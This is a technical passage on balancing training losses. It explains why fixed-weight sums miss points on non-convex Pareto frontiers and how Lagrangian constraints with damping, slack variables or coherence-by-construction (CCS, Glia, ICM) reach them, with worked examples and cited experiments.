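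Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, illustrate the same behavior with a pebble rolling down a tilted plane. Changing the weight tilts the plane. On a frontier that bulges away from the ideal corner, the pebble always rolls to one end or the other, and the tilt affects only how many starting points lead to each end. They add that real frontiers often mix the two shapes, so a small change in the weight can make the outcome jump from one convex piece to another. Developers usually plot only the total loss, so they rarely notice this and may conclude that the weight is very sensitive and needs more tuning.

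### The same beliefs under different losses

The CCS losses measure the same outcomes differently. With x = v² as the coherence loss, the confidence loss r² on a question without signal is

(1 − √x)²/4

This curve is convex, so every v with 0 ≤ v < 1 is the solution for some finite weight. The formulas have changed, but the possible credences are the same as before.

| Coherence loss | Confidence loss | Shape of the frontier | What fixed weights reach |
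|---|---|---|---|
| v | entropy | bulges away from the ideal corner | the two ends |
| v² | entropy | bulges away from the ideal corner | the two ends |
| v | min(p, q) | straight line | the two ends, with a tie at w = 2 |
| v | min(p, q)² | convex | every v below 1 |
| v² | min(p, q)² | convex | every v below 1 |

Squaring the incoherence is therefore not enough to make the frontier convex. At v = 0.2, for example, v² is 0.04 and the entropy is 0.971, which is above the 0.96 on the straight line between the frontier's endpoints. The obstacle in this example is the confidence loss. Entropy hardly changes near 0.5 and falls steeply near 0, so the final steps to certainty reduce it most. The squared min(p, q) does the reverse, because its slope is steepest at 0.5 and vanishes at 0.

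A threshold on a single question's loss permits the same credences after this kind of rescaling, as long as the developer converts the threshold too. For example, requiring v ≤ 0.2 is the same as requiring v² ≤ 0.04 or a Dutch-book profit of at most 0.1. The formula for the other loss can also change without changing the answer, provided that the new formula ranks the permitted credences in the same order. Entropy and min(p, q)² both fall as the shared credence falls from 0.5, so under either one the best permitted outcome at or below 0.5 is 0.4 and 0.4. Above 0.5, the rankings differ. Entropy is the same at 0.6 as at 0.4, so a threshold on v combined with entropy also accepts 0.6 and 0.6, while min(p, q)² favors 0.4 and 0.4.

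### Averaging over many questions

Training minimizes average losses over a dataset, and averaging makes new outcomes attainable. Suppose 100 questions have no signal. The probe could answer 0.4 and 0.4 on all of them, for a mean v of 0.2 and a mean entropy of 0.971. Or it could answer 0.5 and 0.5 on 80 questions and 0 and 0 on the other 20. The mean v is again 0.2, but the mean entropy is 0.8.

Mixtures like this fill in the gap between the two ends. If the probe contradicts itself on a fraction V of the questions and hedges on the rest, the mean v is V and the mean entropy is 1 − V. No other strategy does better, because on each question the entropy is at least 1 − v. The frontier for the averages is therefore the straight line

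mean entropy = 1 − mean v

On this line the total is V + w(1 − V). At a weight of 1 it equals 1 for every V, so hedging on everything, contradicting on everything and every mixture of the two all tie. At any other weight, one end of the line has the lowest total. Unlike B, which was above the segment, the points in the middle lie on it, but a weight still can't select one of them. At a weight of 1, the mixture that training reaches depends on the starting point and on noise.

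Adding questions on which the model does have signal doesn't help. If the probe answers them with 1 and 0, they add nothing to either total. When only half of the questions lack signal, the line runs from a mean entropy of 0.5 at V = 0 to 0 at V = 0.5. Its slope is the same, so the critical weight is still 1. With the squared losses, a developer could correct for the share of questions without signal by changing the weight, but here no weight makes that correction.

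A threshold on the mean can select a point on the line, but it may not be a point the developer wants. A developer who allows a mean v of 0.2 might expect mild incoherence everywhere, but the best solution under that threshold is outright contradiction on a fifth of the questions. The even spread of 0.4 and 0.4 is not on the frontier when the losses are averaged. To get it, the developer would have to cap v on each question separately or use a different measure.

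Rescaling matters here too. The 80/20 mixture has a mean of 0.2 for both v and v², so it meets a threshold of 0.2 on the mean of v but not a threshold of 0.04 on the mean of v². With the squared CCS losses, the even spread does better. Under a threshold of 0.04 on the mean of v², giving 0.4 and 0.4 on every question has a mean confidence loss of 0.16. Contradicting on four questions in 100 and hedging on the other 96 gives the same mean v², but a mean confidence loss of 0.24.

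### A flat frontier in the information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, a method for compressing data, runs into the same straight line. It replaces an input X with a shorter representation T that should keep what is relevant for predicting a label Y. Mutual information, written I(X;T), is the amount by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about X. The method looks for a T with low I(X;T), which means strong compression, and high I(Y;T), which means good prediction. Researchers usually explore the trade-off by maximizing a weighted sum,

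I(Y;T) − β I(X;T)

for different values of the weight β between 0 and 1.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that this fails when the input fully determines the label, as in many classification problems. Two limits apply. T can't contain more information about Y than about X, so I(Y;T) ≤ I(X;T). It also can't contain more information about Y than there is, so I(Y;T) ≤ H(Y), the entropy of the labels. Together these give

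I(Y;T) − β I(X;T) ≤ (1 − β) I(Y;T) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y)

A T that copies the label reaches this bound for every β. It sits at the corner of the frontier, which rises with slope 1 up to that point and is flat after it. For β strictly between 0 and 1, the corner is the only point on the frontier that reaches the bound. At β = 1, every point on the rising line reaches it, and at β = 0, every point on the flat part does. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) states this result as a theorem with the same cases.

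The rising line is built the same way as the line for hedged and contradictory answers. Kolchinsky and colleagues build each point on it by mixing two trivial solutions, so that T copies the label with probability α and is constant with probability 1 − α. The failure can also occur when the line is not exactly straight. If the input only nearly determines the label, with a deviation of size ε, every weight still gives a point within about −ε log ε of the corner.

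They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a neural network with a noisy two-unit bottleneck layer. Training with the weighted sum reached only three points on the curve: full prediction with no compression, the corner, and total compression with no prediction. The theory supplies one number, the critical weight at which the solution switches from the corner to total compression. It puts this weight at β = 1, but in the experiment the switch came at about 0.45, a difference they attribute to practical details of the optimization.

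Their remedy is to square the compression term, maximizing I(Y;T) − β I(X;T)². On the rising line, where each extra unit of I(X;T) adds one unit of I(Y;T), the maximum is at I(X;T) = 1/(2β), so each β gives a different point. In the experiment, the representation had 10 clusters at β = 0.05, 6 at 0.2, 3 at 0.5 and 1 at 2.0. The formula again did not match the experiment exactly. At β = 0.2 it gives 2.5 nats, more than the roughly 2.3 nats that ten equally common digits contain, so the representation should have kept all 10 clusters rather than 6.

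The squared term also didn't control which digits ended up together. One run at β = 0.5 put the digit 1 in one cluster, 7 in another and the other eight digits in a third, while other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently.

A similar change works for the library questions if the developer squares the mean incoherence after averaging, which differs from averaging the squares. Let s be the share of questions without signal. On the straight frontier the objective becomes

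V² + w(s − V)

and its minimum is at V = w/2, as long as that is no more than s. A weight of 0.4 gives a mean v of 0.2. In this idealized case the weight doesn't depend on s, so the developer doesn't need to know how many questions lack signal. The solution still concentrates the incoherence on some questions, and nothing in the objective determines which ones.

Squaring one term is one of a wider family of fixes. *A note on weighted criteria methods for compromise solutions in multi-objective optimization* (1996) considers generalized weighting methods that keep the advantages of linear weights without missing points on non-convex frontiers. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that optimizing under the original constraint, I(X;T) ≤ r, would also recover the whole curve in principle, but many standard optimization tools cannot handle that constraint.

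### Conditions for linear multi-task networks

In the examples so far, the formulas for the losses cause the problem. A model's limited capacity can also cause it, even when every loss is an ordinary squared error. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out exact conditions for one simple class of models. Their network predicts k quantities from the same input, using a shared linear layer with q units followed by a separate linear output for each task.

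If q is at least k, the network has room to give every task its best possible linear prediction. The Pareto frontier is then a single point, and any weights find it. If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for the shared units, and two cases have exact answers:

- With q = 1, weighted sums reach the whole frontier if it is possible to flip the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks have a negative inner product. An inner product is negative when the two sets of predictions tend to point in opposite directions.
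- With q = k − 1, the same test applies to the inverse of the matrix that holds all these inner products.

Hu and colleagues proved that these conditions are sufficient. They also proved that the conditions are necessary under two technical assumptions about the frontier, though they could drop those assumptions for three tasks. They did not analyze widths between 1 and k − 1.

Two tasks always pass the test, because flipping the sign of one makes a negative inner product positive. Three tasks fail if all three inner products are negative, because flipping any one task makes two of them positive but leaves the third negative, and no further flips can make all three positive. If tasks are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the probability that k tasks pass with q = 1 is 2^(−O(k²)), which shrinks very quickly as k grows.

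The attainable outcomes form several curved surfaces that meet in creases. A balanced outcome, with fair performance on every task, can lie at the bottom of a crease, where no plane can touch it without cutting through the surfaces on either side.

Hu and colleagues checked this on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting robot-arm torques, using three tasks that fail the condition and a network with q = 1. They fitted 100,000 models with random loss weights. The solutions clustered near the corners of the frontier and along parts of its edges, so they served one or two tasks well at the expense of the rest. None fell in a large central region where performance is balanced. Two algorithms that treat the losses as separate objectives, MGDA and MGDA-UB, each found a point in that region. The result held for several random initializations.

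The theorem does not apply directly to coherence and confidence, because those losses are not regression tasks and there are only two of them, although adding an accuracy loss or an anchor makes three. It also covers only linear networks with one shared input. It is relevant here because it shows that a model's limited capacity can prevent any fixed weight from reaching balanced outcomes, even though each loss is convex in the model's predictions. Hu and colleagues don't dispute experiments in which well-tuned weighted sums match specialized methods on deep networks, but they argue that existing theory doesn't explain those results.

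### When the problem disappears

This problem does not arise if every loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, the classical case in Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*. *A.7 Multi-objective Optimization*, a textbook appendix that draws on their treatment, states that each Pareto optimal point of a convex problem is the solution for some set of weights. This is because averaging the parameters of two models gives a third model, and convexity means that each of its losses is no higher than the average of that loss for the first two. Some model therefore matches or beats any point on the segment between two models' outcomes, so no frontier point can lie above that segment.

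Neural networks don't meet this condition. Degrave and Korshunova point out that a loss that is convex in the model's output is not enough, because the mapping from parameters to output also shapes the frontier. They consider it hopeless to prove convexity for a network with many weights. The CCS objective is not convex even in the credences. The pairs 1/0 and 0/1 both have a confidence loss of 0, but their average, 0.5/0.5, has a loss of 0.25. Its frontier on questions without signal is still convex, so convex losses are sufficient but not necessary for full coverage.

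Randomizing between models also removes the unreachable region. Hu and colleagues describe a system that uses one trained network with probability t and a second otherwise. Its expected loss on each task is t times the first network's loss plus (1 − t) times the second's, so varying t reaches every point on the segment between the two. With enough such mixtures, the whole frontier is convex, and each point on it minimizes some weighted sum.

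Each new point minimizes a weighted sum, but it isn't the only minimum. The new points lie on straight segments, and a single weight gives every point on a segment the same sum, as it does on the rising line of the information bottleneck. The weight therefore can't select a particular point, but a developer can train the two ends of the segment with two different weights and then set t directly. For the library, a system that hedges 80% of the time and answers 0 and 0 the other 20% has an expected v of 0.2 and an expected entropy of 0.8 bits.

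A fixed answer of 0.4 and 0.4 has the same v as the randomized system and an entropy of 0.971 bits. The randomized system's average credence in each statement is also 0.4. It looks better because it is more confident, but the extra confidence comes from a random draw unrelated to the library's hours.

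## How does training under a constraint work?

The developer chooses the trade-off by setting a threshold on one loss, and the algorithm finds the weight for that loss. This weight is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the loss is above the threshold and falls while it is below. When the frontier between the two losses is non-convex, the basic algorithm does not converge, and it needs a damping term to reach the trade-offs that fixed weights miss.

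### What the two thresholds mean

Either loss can carry the threshold. A developer can cap incoherence and minimize entropy, or cap entropy and minimize incoherence.

A cap of 0.1 on v keeps the sum of the credences in a statement and its negation between 0.9 and 1.1. It also limits a bettor's guaranteed profit to 0.05 per unit staked. Dragonevskiy restates an older result that this profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, measured by the largest change in any one credence. So if v is at most 0.1, moving each credence by at most 0.05 is enough to make them coherent.

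A cap on entropy controls how decisive the answers are. Entropy of at most 0.47 bits means every credence is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, whether or not the answers are right.

Both versions reach the same frontier. For the library question without signal, capping v at 0.1 gives credences of 0.45 and 0.45, with an entropy of 0.993 bits. Capping entropy at 0.993 bits gives the same credences.

The two caps behave differently when a developer doesn't know how much the model knows. Suppose the developer caps mean entropy at 0.5 bits. If 40% of the questions lack signal, the probe can hedge on all of those and stay coherent. If 60% lack signal, the straight frontier for averages requires a mean v of 0.1, and if 80% do, it requires 0.3. The incoherence therefore depends on a share the developer doesn't know, as it did with a fixed weight. A cap of 0.1 on mean v keeps it at or below 0.1 whatever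 the share, and the model's ignorance appears as remaining entropy instead.

### From a threshold to an algorithm

With r as the shared credence and ε as the threshold, the library problem is to minimize entropy(r) subject to v(r) ≤ ε. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, consider the Lagrangian approach a reasonable first choice for such problems in large neural networks. It combines the objective and the cap in one expression:

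L(r, λ) = entropy(r) + λ (v(r) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed r, the largest value of L over λ depends on whether r meets the cap. If v is at or below ε, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is largest at λ = 0, where it equals the entropy. If v is above ε, L grows without limit as λ grows. Choosing r to minimize this largest value therefore rules out every r that breaks the cap and finds the lowest entropy among the rest.

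Training approximates this with alternating gradient steps, a procedure known as gradient descent-ascent. The slope of L with respect to λ is v − ε, so the updates are

λ ← max(0, λ + a (v − ε))

r ← r − b (slope of entropy + λ × slope of v)

where a and b are step sizes. In a neural network, gradients with respect to the network's weights replace the slopes with respect to r. The added cost is small, because training already computes v and each multiplier needs only a few arithmetic operations. Degrave and Korshunova warn against keeping λ positive with a smooth function such as an exponential, because λ should be exactly zero when the model satisfies the cap with room to spare.

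At the solution both updates stop. If the cap binds, v = ε and the slope of the entropy cancels λ times the slope of v. Writing the entropy as h((1 − v)/2) and differentiating with respect to v gives

λ = ½ log₂((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))

| Cap on v | Shared credence | Entropy (bits) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.993 | 0.145 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.971 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.811 | 0.79 |
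| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.286 | 2.12 |

The multiplier is how much the lowest possible entropy rises, in bits per unit of incoherence, when the cap on incoherence is tightened slightly. At a cap of 0.1, tightening the cap by 0.01 should raise the lowest possible entropy by about 0.0014 bits, and the exact increase is also 0.0014 bits.

The multipliers in the table rise as the cap loosens, which is typical of a frontier that bulges away from the ideal corner. On a convex frontier, multipliers fall as the cap loosens. For example, if the developer minimizes min(p, q)² instead of entropy, the multiplier is 0.45 at a cap of 0.1 and 0.25 at a cap of 0.5.

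### Why the plain method oscillates

At every step, the model follows the gradient of entropy + λv, a weighted sum whose weight is the current multiplier. The Lagrangian itself is therefore still subject to the limits of weighted sums, although a threshold can select points that no fixed weight can. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien point out that a fixed weight is the special case in which the multiplier's step size is zero. Here λ weights incoherence, so it is the inverse of the earlier w, and a λ of 0.145 corresponds to a w of about 6.9.

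Knowing the right multiplier in advance doesn't help either. With λ fixed at 0.145, the weighted sum is 1 at v = 0, 1.007 at v = 0.1 and 0.145 at v = 1, so the wanted point is a maximum and gradient descent moves away from it. Degrave and Korshunova simulated solving for the ideal multiplier and then training with it. This worked on a convex frontier, but on a non-convex one some runs ignored the constraint.

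The duality gap measures how far a problem is from one that a single weight can solve. For any λ, the lowest value of L over all credences is a lower bound on the constrained optimum, because L is never higher than the entropy at a point that meets the cap. In the library example, L is lowest at either v = 0 or v = 1, so with a cap of 0.1 the bound is

min(1 − 0.1λ, 0.9λ)

The bound is highest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.9 bits. The constrained optimum is 0.993 bits, so the gap is 0.093 bits. For convex problems, the gap is zero under mild conditions. Here, the solution with the lowest L switches from contradiction to hedging as λ passes 1, so the multiplier rises when it is below 1 and falls when it is above 1.

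Suppose the model minimized L fully at each step, with a = 0.1. One step at v = 1 would raise λ by 0.09, and nine steps at v = 0 would lower it by the same amount. Over the cycle, v would average 0.1 and entropy would average 0.9, but v would never be 0.1 at any step.

With small gradient steps, the movement is smoother but has the same cause. The table shows a calculation for a cap of 0.1, with a = 1 and b = 0.05. It starts from credences of 0.4 and a multiplier of 0. The last two columns include the damping term described below.

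| Step | Multiplier, plain | v, plain | Multiplier, damped | v, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

In the plain run, the multiplier rises as long as v is above the cap of 0.1. By the time v falls below the cap, the multiplier is five times its correct value, and the next step moves the credences past 0.5.

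Plain updates can also get stuck instead of oscillating. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien tested them on a small problem of the same form, minimizing cos x while keeping sin x below a threshold. Depending on the threshold, the updates either oscillated around the solution or stopped at an end of the range, where one of the slopes is zero. Complete hedging is such an end for the library question, because the slope of entropy is zero at a credence of 0.5.

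Degrave and Korshunova describe a simpler method that lowers the constrained loss until it meets the threshold and works on the other loss only while the constraint holds. They warn that the easiest way to meet a constraint can lead to a region where the other loss has almost no gradient. This method can run into the same flat spot, because the easiest way to be coherent is to hedge.

### Damping

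The remedy is to add a quadratic term to the Lagrangian:

L(r, λ) + (c/2)(v − ε)²

This is the augmented Lagrangian near the threshold. For a cap, the full version drops the quadratic penalty once v is well below ε. At v = ε, the added term and its slope are both zero, so the solution doesn't move, but the term adds c to the curvature there. The curvature of the entropy with respect to v is −1.44/(1 − v²), or about −1.46 at v = 0.1. With c above 1.46, the total curves upward at that point, which changes from a maximum to a local minimum, so training that starts close enough settles there.

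In the updates, damping changes the weight on incoherence from λ to λ + c(v − ε). The weight rises as soon as v exceeds the cap and drops as soon as v falls below it, before the multiplier has changed much. In the table's damped run, which uses c = 4, v is 0.099 and the multiplier is 0.144 by the tenth step.

The damping required depends on the solution, which the developer doesn't know beforehand. For the library question, the minimum c is 1.9 at a cap of 0.5 and 7.6 at a cap of 0.9. The minimum also depends on which loss is capped. If the developer caps entropy at 0.993 bits and minimizes v, the solution is the same, but c must be above about 480. Near a credence of 0.5, entropy hardly changes with v, so a penalty on excess entropy adds very little curvature.

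Too much damping also makes the updates unstable. With the step sizes in the table, this happens when c is above about 11, so more damping requires smaller steps.

Platt and Barr brought the method to neural networks in 1987. Their paper, *Constrained Differential Optimization*, combined gradient ascent on the multiplier with a quadratic penalty. They drew on a theorem that some finite penalty strength is always enough near a constrained minimum. One of their tests recovered a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column, from a noisy signal. The method oscillated without the penalty, but any penalty strength from 0.02 to 2.0 damped the oscillations, and 0.2 worked for both 5 × 5 and 20 × 20 matrices.

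Many later researchers instead use proportional-integral (PI) control, a standard engineering method that sets the weight by adding two terms, one proportional to the sum of all past violations and one proportional to the current violation. The damped weight λ + c(v − ε) has the same two parts, since λ itself accumulates past violations. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that, for equality constraints, PI control and the damped method produce the same sequence of models when their coefficients and starting values match. For caps, the sequences differ because the two methods clip the multiplier at zero at different points, but under standard conditions both converge locally to the same solutions.

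The equivalence requires one model update for each multiplier update. If several model updates happen between multiplier updates, only the first is damped, and the rest use a weighted sum with a fixed multiplier. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly in that case.

On the cos x problem, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien found that PI updates reached the exact constrained solution at all eight thresholds they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. Fixed weights can reach only the two ends. The problem has one variable and no noise, so the result confirms the mechanism but is weak evidence of how easily damping works in a large network.

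### Thresholds on the mean and thresholds on each question

A developer can cap the mean of v over a dataset or cap v on every question. On questions without signal, a mean cap of 0.1 allows the mixture described earlier, with 10% contradictory answers, 90% hedged ones and a mean entropy of 0.9 bits. A cap of 0.1 on each question rules out this mixture, and the lowest achievable entropy is then 0.993 bits. The difference of 0.093 bits is again the duality gap.

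A real probe may not find that mixture, since it would need some feature unrelated to the answers, such as question length, to determine which questions it contradicts itself on. But a mean cap does not discourage the mixture.

A mean cap can also become too loose without the developer noticing. If only 5% of the questions lack signal, the probe can contradict itself on all of them and still have a mean v of 0.05, so a cap of 0.1 has no effect.

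Networks train on small samples called mini-batches, which give only a noisy estimate of the mean that the constraint caps. If a tenth of the answers are contradictory, the mean v of a batch of 32 questions has a standard deviation of about 0.05, half the cap. The multiplier fluctuates because it is updated from this noisy estimate.

Capping the loss on every question requires a multiplier for every question. Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) used this scheme for supervised training in *Feasible Learning*, with a cap on the loss of each training example and no other objective. A multiplier rises while its example's loss is above the cap and falls otherwise, so training concentrates on hard examples and largely ignores easy ones. Each mini-batch updates only the multipliers of its own examples. Hard examples, including mislabeled ones, tended to end up with large multipliers.

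A label-free version could cap v on each question and minimize entropy. In the idealized library example, the multiplier would settle at 0.145 on each question without signal and at 0 on each question that the probe answers with 1 and 0. A positive multiplier would then identify a question the model cannot answer. In a real probe the multipliers would be harder to interpret, because they would also reflect trade-offs between questions that share the same weights.

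A model that meets a cap on the training questions may not meet it on new ones. This is a particular concern with per-question caps, because a flexible model can satisfy each one individually without learning a general rule. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) addresses this problem by extending the classical theory of learning from samples to constraints that must hold at individual points. Fixed weights don't avoid the problem, since a low average penalty in training may not carry over to new questions either.

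### Thresholds that no model can meet

The probe can always meet a cap on incoherence alone by hedging, but it may be unable to meet several caps at once. Suppose 80% of the questions lack signal and the developer requires both a mean v of at most 0.1 and a mean entropy of at most 0.5 bits. On the frontier the two means add up to 0.8, but the caps add up to only 0.6. The total violation is therefore at least 0.2 whatever the probe does, so the sum of the two multipliers rises by at least 0.2 times their step size at every update, without limit.

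Platt and Barr describe the same behavior for two contradictory constraints, x = 0 and x = 1. Their method settles on a compromise while the multipliers grow without limit, and they note that one can cap the multipliers. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien see an ever-growing multiplier as a useful warning that the model cannot satisfy the constraint. The warning requires no labels, but a long rise can also mean that the multiplier's step size is too small for training to finish.

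A developer can relax the thresholds, but it is difficult to judge in advance by how much. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) explains that the effect of tightening or loosening one threshold depends in complicated ways on the model, the data and the learning algorithm. It therefore uses resilient constrained learning, which Hounie and colleagues introduced in 2023, to find the relaxation during training.

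The method adds a slack variable u ≥ 0 to the threshold and charges for it. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) gives a version with the quadratic cost (β/2)u². The cap becomes v ≤ ε + u, and the Lagrangian gains the terms (β/2)u² − λu, which are lowest at

u = λ/β

Substituting this into the multiplier update gives

λ ← max(0, λ + a (v − ε − λ/β))

The multiplier now stops growing once the excess v − ε equals λ/β.

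In the example with two caps, equal costs divide the shortfall of 0.2 evenly, giving a mean v of 0.2 and a mean entropy of 0.6. If slack on entropy costs four times as much, the means are 0.26 and 0.54. The ratio of costs fixes the trade-off between the losses, so the developer still has to choose a weight. In the version by Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, which has no objective besides the cost of slack, this weight matters only if the model cannot meet every cap.

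When relaxed training also minimizes an objective, it uses slack even if the original threshold is achievable. Suppose the developer minimizes entropy on the library question with a relaxed cap of 0.1 on v. The solution has v = 0.117 at β = 10 and v = 0.195 at β = 3, almost twice the stated threshold. Results from relaxed training therefore have to include the final slack, because the threshold alone is misleading.

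### Coherence by construction

Some requirements, such as coherence on a contrast pair, are simple enough that a developer can choose an output layer or a correction step that makes violations impossible. Those requirements then need no multiplier.

The probe in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, a method named Glia, computes one score for the statement and one for its negation, s₁ and s₂. Its softmax layer then sets

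p = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂), q = 1 − p

so v is always 0. The loss subtracts a measure of entropy, with a weight of 1, and adds the confidence loss min(p, 1 − p)^0.3, with a weight of 10. The entropy measure is Rényi entropy, a generalization of ordinary entropy with an adjustable parameter, here 0.7. The paper explains that without the confidence loss the credences would collapse to 0.5, and without the entropy term they would collapse to 0 and 1. It reports that the method is relatively insensitive to the two weights.

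The weights strongly favor confidence. On a single question, the total loss is about 7.4 at p = 0.5, 4.6 at p = 0.1 and 0 at complete certainty, so the entropy term only weakens the pull toward certainty. If the activations contain no information about the answer and the same network scores both versions, the two scores are equal and p stays at 0.5 whatever the weights are. In practice, activations usually differ in irrelevant ways, and a probe can lower this loss by amplifying those differences.

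Projection can also make a probe coherent after training, by replacing its credences with the nearest coherent ones. CCS effectively does this when it makes predictions, because it averages p and 1 − q. Credences of 0.8 and 0.4 give (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 for the statement, the same value as the projection. On a question without signal, p and q are equal, so the prediction is always 0.5, even though the CCS loss favors credences of 0.4 and 0.4. The balance of losses still matters, because it affects which direction in the activations the probe learns.

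Projection is safer than rescaling the credences to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a statement 0.2 and its negation 0.05.

| | Credences | Brier score if true | Brier score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 and 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Rescaled | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Projected | 0.575 and 0.425 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

Rescaling turns two credences near zero into a confident answer, which worsens the score if the statement is false. Dragonevskiy proved that projection improves the score whether the statement is true or false, by at least the squared distance that the credences move, which is 0.28 here.

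The proof also covers partial corrections. Checking full coherence across many logically related statements is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general, but projecting small groups of statements still cannot worsen the Brier score. Projection requires the model's credence in every statement of a group and knowledge of how the statements are related. If a user asks only whether the library is open, the credence goes uncorrected unless the system also queries the negation.

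Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, uses both a weight and a correction step. It searches for true/false labels for a whole dataset and then fine-tunes a language model on them. The score of a set of labels is

U = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistencies

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives each label when it sees the other labeled examples. It plays a similar role to the confidence loss and, like that loss, has a useless solution, in this case giving every example the same label. Inconsistencies are pairs of labels that cannot both hold, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

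Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search ran slowly. At 50, the penalty for inconsistency is very small. If the model's probability for a single label rises from 0.60 to 0.63, the score increases by about 2.4, which outweighs the penalty for one inconsistent pair even if the formula counts the pair in both orders. This may be why they found that maximizing the score alone left many inconsistencies.

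They therefore added a repair step. Whenever a new label creates an inconsistent pair, the algorithm lists the consistent ways to label that pair and selects the highest-scoring one. It then always keeps the change if it raises the score. If the change lowers the score, the algorithm keeps it with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is a temperature that falls during the search.

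Under this rule, when T = 10, the search accepts a 0.1 drop in mutual predictability with probability 0.61 if α is 50 and 0.82 if α is 20. Lowering α therefore speeds up the search and gives consistency more weight, so the developer cannot adjust one without the other.

The consistency requirement mattered more on some tasks than on others. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, removing it made results only moderately worse. On Alpaca, where the task is to choose the better of two assistant replies, without it the search almost always gave every example the same label.

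The full method reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with 92.0% for training on correct labels. On Alpaca it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from human annotators. Wen and colleagues also built a task that the method could not solve, in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance because this rule was unrelated to the model's idea of a good poem.

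## Do constraints beat tuned weights in experiments?

In published experiments, constraints do best when a developer wants to reach a stated loss level in few training runs. The evidence that they beat carefully tuned weights is much weaker. The closest comparisons come from robots, image models and language models, and they balance losses other than coherence and confidence.

### Small problems with a stated target

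In their position paper on constraints, Ramirez and colleagues test fixed weights and constrained optimization on small problems. On the cos x problem from the last section, fixed weights reach only the two ends of the range, while damped updates found the constrained solution at all eight thresholds.

All eight runs used the same damping strength, about 12 in the units of the library example. The same curvature calculation shows that, for a threshold ε on sin x, damping must exceed (1 − ε²)^(−3/2), which is 1.0 at a threshold of 0.1, 4.6 at 0.8 and 12.1 at 0.9. The damping was therefore well above the minimum for every threshold in these runs, but it would have been roughly at the minimum for 0.9.

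Their classification task is a better test of tuning effort. The data are 400 points in two dimensions, half in each class, and a straight line can separate the classes. A linear classifier must give class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. Since only half of the points belong to class 0, meeting this requirement costs accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, both as penalty coefficients and as step sizes for the multiplier. These are six of them:

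| Value | Class 0 probability, fixed coefficient | Accuracy | Class 0 probability, Lagrangian step size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.75% | 60% | 96.25% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 99.75% | 70% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54% | 99.50% | 70% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75% | 74.00% | 70% | 84.25% |
| 4.6 | 89% | 50.25% | 70% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.00% | 70% | 84.25% |

None of the 20 coefficients came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The other five step sizes were zero or too small for the multiplier to grow enough in 10,000 steps. The closest coefficient gave a training accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% for the Lagrangian runs, though part of this difference is because that coefficient overshot the target by five points.

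In a footnote, Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep may well find a working coefficient between 1 and 2.15. The multiplier ended at 1.83 in 14 of the 15 successful runs, and these runs used no damping, so a fixed coefficient near 1.83 would probably work too. So the experiment shows that the step size is easier to choose than the coefficient, but it doesn't show that weighted sums can't reach the target.

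They also trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active. To find a coefficient that brought the share of active weights within one percentage point of 50%, they started from two extreme values and repeatedly halved the range on a logarithmic scale:

| Run | Coefficient | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
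| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The position paper cites a 2022 paper by Gallego-Posada and several of the same researchers, which reports that a constrained method can solve the problem in one run. The position paper also times five constrained runs of its own, but it does not report the share of active weights they reached. Overshooting did little harm to training accuracy here, which was at least 99.96% in all seven runs.

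A constrained run takes slightly longer than a penalized one. The median time over five runs rose from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes (1.6%) for the digit network and from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds (5.2%) for the classification task. For the digit network, seven penalized runs take 57 minutes and one constrained run takes about 8. The time saved shrinks if a developer needs several attempts to find a step size or damping strength.

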